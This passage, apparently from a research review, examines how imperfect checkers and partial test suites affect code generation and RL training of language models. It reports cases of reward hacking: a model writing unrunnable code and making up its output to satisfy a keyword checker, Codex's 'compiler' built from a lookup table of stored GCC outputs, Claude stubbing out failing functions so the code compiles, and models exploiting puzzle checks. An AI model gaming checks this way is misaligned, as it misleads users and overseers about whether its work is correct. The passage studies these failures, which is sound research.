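Economists have long known a form of this problem. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when only some can be measured. In one of their examples, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores could put less effort into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

In the simplest version of their model, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so any bonus for the measurable part draws all the effort to it. But the model also allows for people who will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it. If the unmeasured part is essential, the best contract can then be a fixed wage with no bonus.

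That solution doesn't transfer well to training a language model, because a model learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every answer, while a teacher on a fixed salary still teaches. A developer can train for less time or use the reward for only part of the training, but then has to teach the model the missing skill some other way.

### When the argument fails

The theorem assumes that neglecting one property frees something that improves another, but this is often false in programming. For example, Python's built-in sort keeps tied items in their original order, so a program that uses it puts the two Smiths on the staff list in the right order even if no test covers them. Getting their order wrong would take extra work.

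The checked and unchecked properties may also not compete in practice, because solving the task is the easiest way to pass. A lookup table is an easy way to pass ten fixed sorting tests. If the suite draws new random lists on each run, the table would need an entry for every possible list, and writing a sorting program is far less work. The suite still doesn't test every list, but getting the untested ones wrong would save little work.

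Whether errors move to unchecked properties depends on the easiest way for a given model to pass the checks. A task that is easy for one model may be hard enough for another that taking a shortcut is easier than solving it.

### When the checker supplies the reward

In reinforcement learning with a checker, a model writes a group of solutions to each task, and the checker gives each one a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training algorithm makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If all the solutions in a group pass, or all fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

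Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled what happens when such a checker makes random errors. A correct solution earns an average reward of *t* and a wrong one an average of *f*, so the advantage of being correct is *t* − *f*, or Youden's index. In the notation used so far, with *s* for the overall chance of passing and η for the learning rate, the share of correct solutions changes at the rate

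*dp/dτ = η (t − f) p²(1 − p)² / √(s(1 − s))*

where τ is training time. Everything on the right except *t* − *f* is positive as long as *p* is between 0 and 1. So if the checker passes correct solutions more often than wrong ones, *p* rises towards 1. If *t* equals *f*, training has no consistent effect, and if *t* is less than *f*, the model gets steadily worse.

The ceiling for sampling was 16.8% with *p* = 1%, *t* = 1 and *f* = 5%. But in the model by Rad and colleagues, training with the same error rates eventually succeeds every time, because training raises *p*, and precision rises with it.

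The errors still slow learning, especially on hard tasks. By the formula, a model trained with a checker whose *f* is 5% learns about 40% as fast as it would with a perfect checker when *p* is 1%, but only 4% as fast when *p* is 0.01%. A model that never produces a correct solution learns nothing from either checker.

Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python tasks with artificial errors and found the predicted change of direction at *t* = *f*. But real training runs end, so a model that learns more slowly can finish with a lower score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the model in these experiments scored 20.8 without errors. With *t* − *f* at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts. As with sampling, *t* − *f* alone didn't determine the result.

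### How much random error can training tolerate?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this with Qwen3 8B on MBPP. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result, pass or fail, for a whole group of solutions. They resampled these errors each time they gave the model a task.

Without errors, the trained model scored 0.890 on validation problems. Reversing up to 20% of groups changed this score by no more than 1 percentage point. Reversing 25% lowered it by 1.4 points, 30% by 2.0 points, and 40% substantially.

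Averaging explains much of this. Reversing a group's test results reverses the model's update from that group. If 20% of groups are reversed, 80% of the updates point the right way and 20% point the opposite way, so the average update is 60% of the original. At 50%, the updates from the test results cancel out.

Plesner and colleagues warn against treating 20% as a safe threshold. The 95% confidence interval at that level runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and all the scores come from the same 90 validation problems. The best score also varied with the kind of error. It was 0.864 when they reversed results for 10% of individual solutions, 0.891 when they reversed whole groups instead, and 0.900 without errors, although some of these settings had only two runs.

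Their experiment also provides little evidence about partial test suites. The "error-free" runs used the three original MBPP tests per task both to train the model and to score it, so none of these results can show mistakes that those tests miss. Plesner and colleagues say their artificial errors don't model persistent blind spots.

Some models tolerate fewer reward errors than others. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed for 40% of maths questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

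### Errors that stay in one place

The equation by Rad and colleagues assumes that every wrong solution has the same chance *f* of passing. But an ordinary test suite gives the same program the same result every time, so some wrong programs always pass and the rest always fail.

Suppose 5% of a generator's wrong programs always pass. With *p* = 1% and *t* = 1, *f* is still 5% and *t* − *f* is still 0.95, but a wrong program that passes now gets the same reward as a correct one. If training makes all passing programs more common by the same factor, 16.8% of programs end up correct, which is the same ceiling as sampling. Rad and colleagues find that when several correct solutions compete, the one most common at the start takes over. If the same is true of all passing solutions, a common wrong one could displace the correct ones entirely.

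Knowing the error rates doesn't solve this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for random errors by replacing the reward *r* with (*r* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). In the example, a pass then counts as 1 and a failure as about −0.05. If each wrong program passes 5% of the time, its average reward is exactly zero, but a wrong program that passes every time still gets 1.

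Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation assumes the error rates don't depend on the solution's content. They report that their corrections still helped under some kinds of error that break this assumption. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one of the corrections failed, even when it used the true error rates, because the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes.

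Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic checker errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the task or the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a perfect checker is easy to write, and added errors to that checker.

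Moderate random errors in the checker delayed learning but had little effect on the final score. Systematic false rejects did the same, because the models learned to avoid them. For example, when the checker rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

Systematic false accepts were worse. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50, nearly all wrong answers passed. Almost every answer then received the same reward, so the model had little to learn from and stopped improving.

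In another experiment, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it but otherwise did the arithmetic normally, and accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

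The two words show when an unchecked property stops improving and when it gets worse. Saying "Certainly" doesn't interfere with arithmetic, but replacing the arithmetic with imaginary code does. Egashira and colleagues measured this for many short phrases by comparing how often answers with and without the phrase were correct before training. Common phrases that went with wrong answers led to collapse, while common phrases that went with correct answers usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers tended to disappear, because correct answers received more reward.

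The initial *f* did not predict the outcome well. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of accepted answers to one side of the correct value, fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but the models ended up worse. The narrower range consistently rewarded errors in one direction, so guesses that were too high and too low no longer balanced out.

Using a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to turn most of the plateaus into delays. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing whatever the faulty checker accepted, alongside correct reasoning.

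### Do models learn the gaps in more realistic checkers?

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, so the results don't show whether models find gaps that arise in ordinary use. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a checker with a more natural weakness. The task is to find a general rule that explains which trains in a set of examples travel east. The checker tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for those examples, so an answer can pass without containing a rule. A stricter checker also tests the answer on the same trains under different names, and a real rule still passes.

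Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model differed only in the checker used to train them. When the weaker checker supplied the reward, both checkers' scores rose together until about step 250, so a test at step 200 would have revealed almost nothing wrong. After that, the weaker checker's score kept climbing while the stricter one's levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

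Helff and colleagues also gave finished models tasks of increasing difficulty. They counted about 40 shortcuts in the easier ten levels and about 460 in the harder ten, which fits the idea that models take shortcuts when solving the task properly takes a lot of work. But GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of these shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took none at its lowest reasoning setting and more than 80 at its highest. Models without this kind of training took no shortcuts, but neither did some models with it. For closed models, Helff and colleagues had to presume how the developers trained them.

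In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models number puzzles and rewarded them for either solving the puzzle or interfering with the check. They recorded separately whether each solution was actually correct, and never used that record for training. Interfering with the check is different from a fault that no test covers, but the experiment also tests whether models learn to exploit a gap that is always in the same place.

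Only two of eight models learned the exploit through reinforcement learning alone, while the other six improved at the puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues then trained those six on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of the examples contained the exploit. They had been filtered by reward, but the exploits remained because they earned the reward too. At their peak, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B used the exploit in 80–90% of their attempts, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly used it at all. When the team removed the examples containing the exploit from the data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model's exploitation stayed near zero, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles.

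*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a similar result in the same environment with 10% contaminated examples. A model trained on the imperfect reward quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a reward for resembling the examples kept exploitation low.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran the most direct test with an ordinary suite. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original tests as the reward or the extra MBPP+ tests. The original tests average three per task, and the extra tests average 105. He trained the model with five random seeds per reward, for 400 steps each, and preregistered the main comparison.

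On held-out tasks, the model trained with the extra tests did 0.20 percentage points better. The upper 95% bound on its advantage was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set. The original tests had inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but this made no measurable difference to the model's ability.

The amount of reward that went to false accepts stayed flat during training. This is milder than in the simple calculation above, where wrong programs that pass become more common in step with correct ones. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and Zhang concludes that training probably selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones.

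Zhang checked all 2,821 of these programs and judged that about 48% had real bugs. Many of the rest failed the extra tests because of problems with the tests themselves. The loss may be small partly because the gap was smaller than the test results suggested.

Two other small models gave broadly similar results. But MBPP tasks are short and fairly easy, and 400 steps might be too short a run for a shortcut to emerge. Helff and colleagues used a larger model and harder tasks, and their gap appeared at about step 250. Zhang continued some training to 800 steps and still found no growth, but he doesn't claim this would hold for larger models.

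### Why the results differ

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than how often they occur. Random errors mostly slow training, whereas errors that a model can learn to trigger can stop or reverse it. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the results of Plesner and colleagues, who redrew the errors each time, and those of Helff and colleagues, who left a fixed gap in the checker.

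It doesn't fully explain Zhang's result, since his gaps were fixed too. A likely reason is that they differed from task to task:

| Study | Which wrong solutions pass | Does one habit work across tasks? | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Random ones | No | Little measured loss up to 20% error |
| Egashira and colleagues | Those with a certain word | Yes | Plateau or collapse |
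| Helff and colleagues | Those that fit the examples without a rule | Yes | Growing gap from about step 250 |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Those that interfere with the check | Yes | Two of eight models learned to do it |
| Zhang | Particular mistakes on particular tasks | Probably not | No measurable loss on held-out tasks |

A model uses the same parameters for every task, so a habit that earns reward on all of them is reinforced each time. A mistake that passes on one MBPP task may fail on the next, so careful programming can still earn the most reward overall. In the largest group of false accepts that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on a single trick. But no study in the table varied this factor while holding the others constant, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

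The model also has to produce the shortcut occasionally before training can reinforce it. This probably explains why a few contaminated examples made such a difference for Khalifa and colleagues.

The evidence is thin for the tasks where partial test suites matter most. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used maths problems. They found no training studies of agents that work on software over many steps, like those tested on SWE-bench. Like Iyengar, they recommend remeasuring a checker's error rates as the generator changes, which for training means measuring them at both the start and the end.

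## How much of a whole program does its test suite capture?

Most of the experiments described so far used tasks with short solutions. Programs such as databases and compilers have many features, and people use several at once. A feature can pass all its own tests and still fail when used with another.

### Why combinations outgrow features

Testing 20 features one at a time takes as few as 20 tests, but those features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Forty features form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A suite that grows in proportion to the number of features therefore covers a shrinking share of the combinations.

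Many combinations of features are harmless because the features share no code or data, but even rare failures add up when someone uses several features together. Suppose every feature works alone, and each pair has a 95% chance of working together, independently of the other pairs. A test that uses five features involves ten pairs, so its chance of passing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This program would score 100% on tests of single features and about 60% on tests of five, even if its author took no shortcuts.

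### Visible tests for features, held-out tests for combinations

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far coding agents fall short on such combinations. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating system kernel, with reference solutions of about 1,500 to 110,000 lines.

For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and visible tests that each check one feature. It writes a program, runs the visible tests and revises the program over many steps. Held-out tests then check the same features in combination. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether a query can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A held-out test can require all three in one query. According to the specification, people will combine features this way. The reference solution passes both sets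 of tests.

Zhao and colleagues subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible pass rate and call the difference the "reward hacking gap". The gap is calculated over tests, not programs, so it is a poor measure of how many programs are wrong. A program that passes every visible test and 95% of the held-out ones is a false accept, but its gap is only 5 points.

The experiments covered about 2,000 runs of Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their held-out scores varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between visible and held-out scores was roughly 43 to 48 points.

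Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks above 25,000, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

Zhao and colleagues say that the gap scales "predictably" with size, but the fit has an *R*² of only 0.21, so size leaves most of the variation unexplained. They note that some small tasks have difficult interactions and some large ones divide neatly into parts. The larger tasks also have far fewer visible tests for their size:

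| Reference solution | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Above 25,000 | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

The trend combines two effects, since large programs have more interactions and here also had about a ninth as many tests per line. If the number of visible tests had grown with the program, the gap might have grown more slowly.

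Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores. Stronger and weaker models had almost the same visible scores, so nearly all of the difference came from the held-out tests. Someone who saw only the visible results could switch to a cheaper model without noticing that its programs were worse.

### Does more searching help?

Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of using the visible score to guide an agent. AIDE keeps a tree of program versions and usually extends the one with the best score. Linear repeatedly revises a single version. Autoresearch does the same but keeps the best version found so far.

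None of the three reliably closed the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the 90th-percentile gap often grew in later steps. Autoresearch kept the typical gap flatter than the other two did, but it produced the largest gap when paired with Codex. OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, which builds search agents, and three of the four helped develop AIDE. The results don't consistently favour their own method, so bias towards it is less of a worry. They may still have an interest in presenting the wider problem as large.

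An earlier study by the same team, included with the paper, used 43 tasks in which agents had to speed up small pieces of GPU code. The agents saw how fast each piece ran on its own, but the hidden measure was the speed of a full training run that used it. The share of tasks with a visible speedup exceeded the share with a speedup in the full run by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 points at step 100.

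The team counted a task as reward hacking if the piece of code ran faster alone but the full training run didn't. This definition is too broad because it can count an honest improvement as a hack. If the code takes up 1% of a training run, doubling its speed shortens the run by only 0.5%, which random variation in timing could easily hide.

### A compiler made of stored answers

The clearest exploit in SpecBench came from the task of writing a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler installed on the machine, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the program it was given and produced instructions that printed the stored output. The "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

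Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE discarded it in favour of the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. Those tests had measured the real compiler fairly accurately, with a gap of only 10 points, but they became useless as a measure once the search had a version that could exploit them.

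The table works the same way as the lookup table that passes ten fixed sorting tests. The task has only 46 visible tests and its reference solution has 50,000 lines, so storing the answers is far less work than writing a compiler.

### Is the whole gap reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues argue that any positive gap shows an agent gaming the visible tests. The held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets. But a gap shows only that the program is wrong, since an agent that tried to meet the whole specification and failed would also produce one, as in the 95% example.

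Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare, which supports this objection. The most common failure was what they call feature isolation, in which each feature has its own code and the parts don't share the information they need. They say this isn't deliberate reward hacking. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It could join tables and group rows, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

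They also tested whether agents would do better if the visible tests included combinations. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They conclude that some combinations are hard to implement. On those tasks, agents still failed when they knew exactly what to aim for, which looks more like a lack of ability than of incentive.

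Even the improvement on the database task is hard to interpret. Adding difficult visible tests can lower the visible score, which narrows the gap without making the program better. The task also has only 11 held-out tests, so each one is worth 9 points.

The trend across models fits both explanations. Weaker models may fail to combine features, or they may take more shortcuts because doing the work properly is harder for them. A better test would compare these agents with others that had the same specification and budget but weren't given the visible tests. If both groups did equally well on the held-out tests, pursuing the visible score couldn't have caused the failures.

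The held-out tests for the compiler also check more than combinations of features, since 61 of the 299 test whether it rejects invalid programs. The visible tests cover features such as arithmetic and pointers. A compiler that combined every feature correctly but never rejected an invalid program would score at most 80%.

Most of the gap is therefore probably ordinary failure that the visible tests didn't detect. A user who relies on those tests gets a faulty program either way. But the remedies differ, since better monitoring might catch a table of stored answers but wouldn't help an agent that can't design a database. Misdirected effort, like that of the programmer in the earlier example who was paid only for speed, may lie between the two. An agent that gets credit for separate features has little reason to spend time on the design that would connect them.

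### A C compiler that passed 99% of its tests

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described a much larger attempt to write a C compiler. He reported that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks without active human intervention and wrote about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites he used. One was the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 C programs that developers use to test compilers.

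The earlier Claude Opus 4.5 had also produced a compiler that could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. For that model, the suites left out much of the difficulty of writing a usable compiler. The new compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor, and databases such as SQLite and PostgreSQL.

Getting the compiler there took more than the test suites. Once the agents had reached 99%, Carlini had them compile small open-source projects, and then Linux. Linux is one huge program, so at first all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler the rest. If the resulting system worked, the fault wasn't in the new compiler's files. If it failed, the agents could narrow down which files were responsible by giving some of them back to GCC. Even after each file worked in this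 setup, the agents had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

Carlini also wrote new tests whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes. He writes that the checker has to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem.

The compiler still couldn't produce compact enough code for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, so it called GCC for that stage. Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were unreliable, and some projects didn't compile. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

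Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random programs to test compilers, exposed more faults in Carlini's compiler. Regehr (2026), a Csmith developer, reports that it silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. He places the compiler above a student project but far below GCC.

Compilers written by people have had the same problem, although they started from a much higher standard. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown faults found during three years of testing with Csmith. Every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

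Zhao and colleagues ran Carlini's compiler on their own C compiler tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The compiler passed over 97% of the combination tests that used valid programs. If that rate applies to all 238 valid held-out programs, it accepted at least 43 of the 61 invalid ones.

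Zhao and colleagues explain that the torture suite checks whether valid programs run correctly, but not whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have revealed this fault.

The 83.3% may also overstate how well the compiler works, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from the torture suite, which guided its development. If it passed all 150, it passed 99 of the other 149, or 66%. But 61 of those 149 tests use invalid programs, so the lower figure mostly reflects one neglected requirement, handling such programs correctly.

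Zhao and colleagues describe the project as developed under continuous human supervision, with the torture suite as its only test. Carlini instead describes agents working by themselves, with several suites and many real programs as tests. The measurements by Zhao and colleagues are still valid, but they don't support the conclusion that careful human guidance leaves the same kind of gap.

### A rewrite that passed every test

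Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and also bundles code, installs packages and runs tests. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it mostly in Zig. In May 2026, he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate about 535,000 lines of it into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

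The existing test suite could test the new version because the tests are in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. On one version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Before Sumner merged the new code, it passed every test on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were actually running.

He later counted 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old version and failed in the new one. His team has fixed all of them. Several needed an unusual combination of conditions:

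- Updating a web page while a developer edited its code failed in some cases, but only in release builds, for projects that used both React and a certain way of serving pages. Rust had removed a necessary step from release builds because the step was inside a debugging check.
- Reading a file as text crashed Bun if the file used the UTF-16 encoding, began with a certain marker and then had an odd number of bytes.
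- One command printed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr", because the code for a link ended right before the code for a colour.

In another regression, the translation left a temporary number in place, which cut how many long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects exceeded this limit, but presumably no test did.

Nineteen regressions is few for about 780,000 lines of Rust, but the count includes only those that people had found within eight weeks of the merge. The code was already in wide use by then. Claude Code had run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy.

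Other things besides the test suite helped the translation succeed. Claude translated the old program file by file, so it rarely had to work out what a feature should do. Sumner and Claude first wrote a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust, and at least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change for errors. The Rust compiler also rejected a lot of faulty code, at one point reporting about 16,000 errors.

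The Rust compiler is itself a partial checker. When Sumner told Claude to get the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty ones that compiled. He changed the reviewers' instructions to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

After the merge, the team added a tool that feeds random input to every parser in Bun. The tool has run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. That is a small number for so many runs, but the existing tests had missed these faults.

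The old version shows the limits of the suite more directly. Sumner says the new release fixes 128 bugs that are reproducible in the last Zig version. The team ran its tests on every change to that version, so most of these bugs had presumably passed the suite.

A direct translation is also easier for any test suite to check, because its mistakes are mostly small departures from a working program, as the competent programmer hypothesis assumes. If an agent had to write Bun from scratch, the same tests might accept a much larger share of wrong programs.

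### Rebuilding programs without seeing the tests

The compiler and Bun are single projects that their own developers chose to write about, and less successful attempts may go unreported. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) provides a more systematic test with 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. An agent gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has to write a program that behaves the same way, using any programming language but without internet access.

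The agent never sees the tests used to grade its work (248,853 in total), but it can run the original program on any input and see the correct output. It gets no list of inputs to try, whereas agents in SpecBench get a short list with the expected results.

Across nine models, no agent passed all the tests for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. The agents had no visible tests to game, so gaming them can't explain these results. This suggests that much of the failure in SpecBench could also occur without gaming, although the tasks differ and the scores aren't directly comparable.

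Lack of time wasn't the main obstacle either. Agents could take up to 1,000 steps and six hours, but in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs they submitted a program before reaching a limit. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls per task. The agents either believed they had finished or gave up, and they had to decide for themselves which inputs to compare.

Sumner's agents could read the original source code, which may explain much of the contrast with Bun. They also used a newer model that neither ProgramBench nor SpecBench tested.

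Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even their hidden tests are incomplete. This doesn't affect the result that no program passed, because extra tests could only make passing harder. The 95% figure is less secure, since a program might pass most of the tests and still lack features that no test uses. They also warn that the share of tests passed isn't a reliable measure of how much of a program works. The tests also don't measure speed or memory use.

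An agent wrote the tests by exploring each program and its source code, and kept adding tests for lines that no test had run yet. For a sample of 100 programs, the resulting suites ran 79.7% of the lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. But for 12 projects whose developers maintain tests of the whole program, the generated suites averaged 62.2% and the developers' suites 66.1%. For Doxygen, which produces documentation from source code, the generated tests ran only 13% of the lines.

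To see whether the tests check the results, Yang and colleagues also ran them on a dummy program that was obviously wrong. The dummy passed 18.5% of the tests in an early version of the suite. After they added a tool that flags weak assertions, the dummy passed 3.7%, and they removed those tests. This gets rid of tests that almost any program would pass, but the remaining tests can still miss subtler faults in a serious attempt.

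Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the original programs. More compact code may explain some of the gap, and many models chose Python, which usually needs fewer lines than C or Rust. But part of the gap is probably missing behaviour, including some that the hidden tests don't cover.

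## How many more tests would close the gap?

The SWE-bench audits exposed wrong patches by adding tests, but they don't show how many tests would be enough. Under favourable assumptions, fairly few would be, and the number needed grows slowly even if the generator produces millions of candidates.

### The favourable case

Suppose a tester draws inputs at random from real use and can judge every output correctly. A program that goes wrong on 1% of real inputs has a 99% chance of passing one test, and a 0.99^*m* chance of passing *m* independent tests. For 300 tests, that chance is 4.9%.

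With more candidates, some bad ones pass by luck. If a generator writes 1,000 programs that each go wrong on 1% of inputs, about 49 of them pass all 300 tests. The chance that at least one bad program passes is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. So for *N* candidates, the chance that any program with an error rate above *e* passes every test is at most

*N(1 − e)^m*

Because 1 − *e* is never more than exp(−*e*), the tester can hold this chance to *d* with

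*m = (ln N + ln(1/d)) / e*

tests. For an error rate of 1% and a 5% risk, the numbers are:

| Candidates | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 991 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,682 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2,372 |

Every thousandfold increase in the search adds only about 691 tests.

This calculation comes from machine learning theory, where the tests are labelled examples and the candidates are hypotheses that might explain them. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) repeats the theorem and its proof from *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987). *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes* (Ngo, 2011) traces the formula for the number of examples back to Valiant's 1984 work.

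The result also changes the earlier analysis of sampling, in which *f* was fixed and precision had a ceiling. If every wrong program fails on 1% of inputs, 300 tests give an *f* of about 5%. On a task where one sample in 10,000 is correct, precision is then 0.2%. With 917 tests, *f* falls to 0.01% and precision rises to 50%.

A program that passes may still be wrong on up to 1% of inputs, which would make it a false accept under a strict specification. The formula therefore limits an accepted program's error rate but does not guarantee that the program is correct.

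### Short programs and lookup tables

The candidates can be all possible programs of a certain length, including ones nobody has written. At 8 bits per character, there are at most 2^8,000 programs of 1,000 characters, so the formula requires about 555,000 tests to cover them all. If a program of that length passes every test, its error rate is probably at most 1%, even if its author read the tests first.

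This guarantee doesn't cover a lookup table, because the table gets longer as the suite grows. Kearns and Vazirani note in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* that a learner can always store the examples in a table, and that nobody would expect such a table to predict anything. At an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a guarantee only if the program has less than one bit for every 69 tests, and a table needs at least several bits per test. Codex's "compiler" of stored answers had about 63 lines for each visible test, so passing nearly all the visible tests was very weak evidence that it could compile anything else.

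### Rare failures

The formula divides by *e*, so the number of tests rises quickly as failures get rarer. A tester needs about three million tests to rule out an error rate of one in a million for a single candidate, and about 17 million if there are a million candidates.

Someone or something has to supply the right answers for three million tests, even if running them takes little compute. A person who judged one output a minute without a break would need almost six years.

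If the three tests of a typical MBPP task were random draws from real use, passing them would rule out only error rates above 63%, at 95% confidence. Under the same assumption, passing the 105 tests of MBPP+ would rule out error rates above 2.8%. Programmers usually choose tests they expect to reveal bugs, so a handwritten suite may do considerably better than a random one of the same size, but we can't calculate how much better from the formula.

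Whether a failure on one input in a million matters depends on the program. A program that handles a billion requests a day would fail a thousand times a day. For a security hole, the error rate in ordinary use hardly matters, because an attacker looks for an input that triggers it.

### When the generator learns from the tests

The proof assumes that the bad program exists before the tests are drawn. With feedback, the generator writes its programs after the tests exist and can fit those programs to the test results.

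Suppose the tests are 1,682 yes-or-no questions, and the generator is given the questions and its total score after each submission, but not the answers. It first submits a table that answers "no" to everything, then changes one answer at a time. Each change moves the score up or down by one, which reveals the right answer to that question. After 1,683 submissions, every answer has been revealed, and the next table passes. On new questions, that table is no better than the first one. The same 1,682 tests would have been enough to evaluate a million candidates that didn't depend on the tests.

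If the questions are also hidden, how much the generator can learn depends on what the checker reports. Suppose the checker reports only whether the whole suite passed, and the search stops at the first pass. Every report before the last is then a failure, so a generator whose random choices were fixed in advance would try the same candidates in the same order whatever the tests were, until one passed. The logarithmic formula still holds, even if the generator revises its program after every failure.

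If the checker reports how many tests passed, each new program can depend on which of *m* + 1 possible scores the previous one received. After 100 rounds, the generator might have reached any of (*m* + 1)^100 programs. The formula then gives about 117,000 tests, compared with 761 for 100 candidates fixed in advance. Fewer tests might be enough in practice, but this argument doesn't guarantee it.

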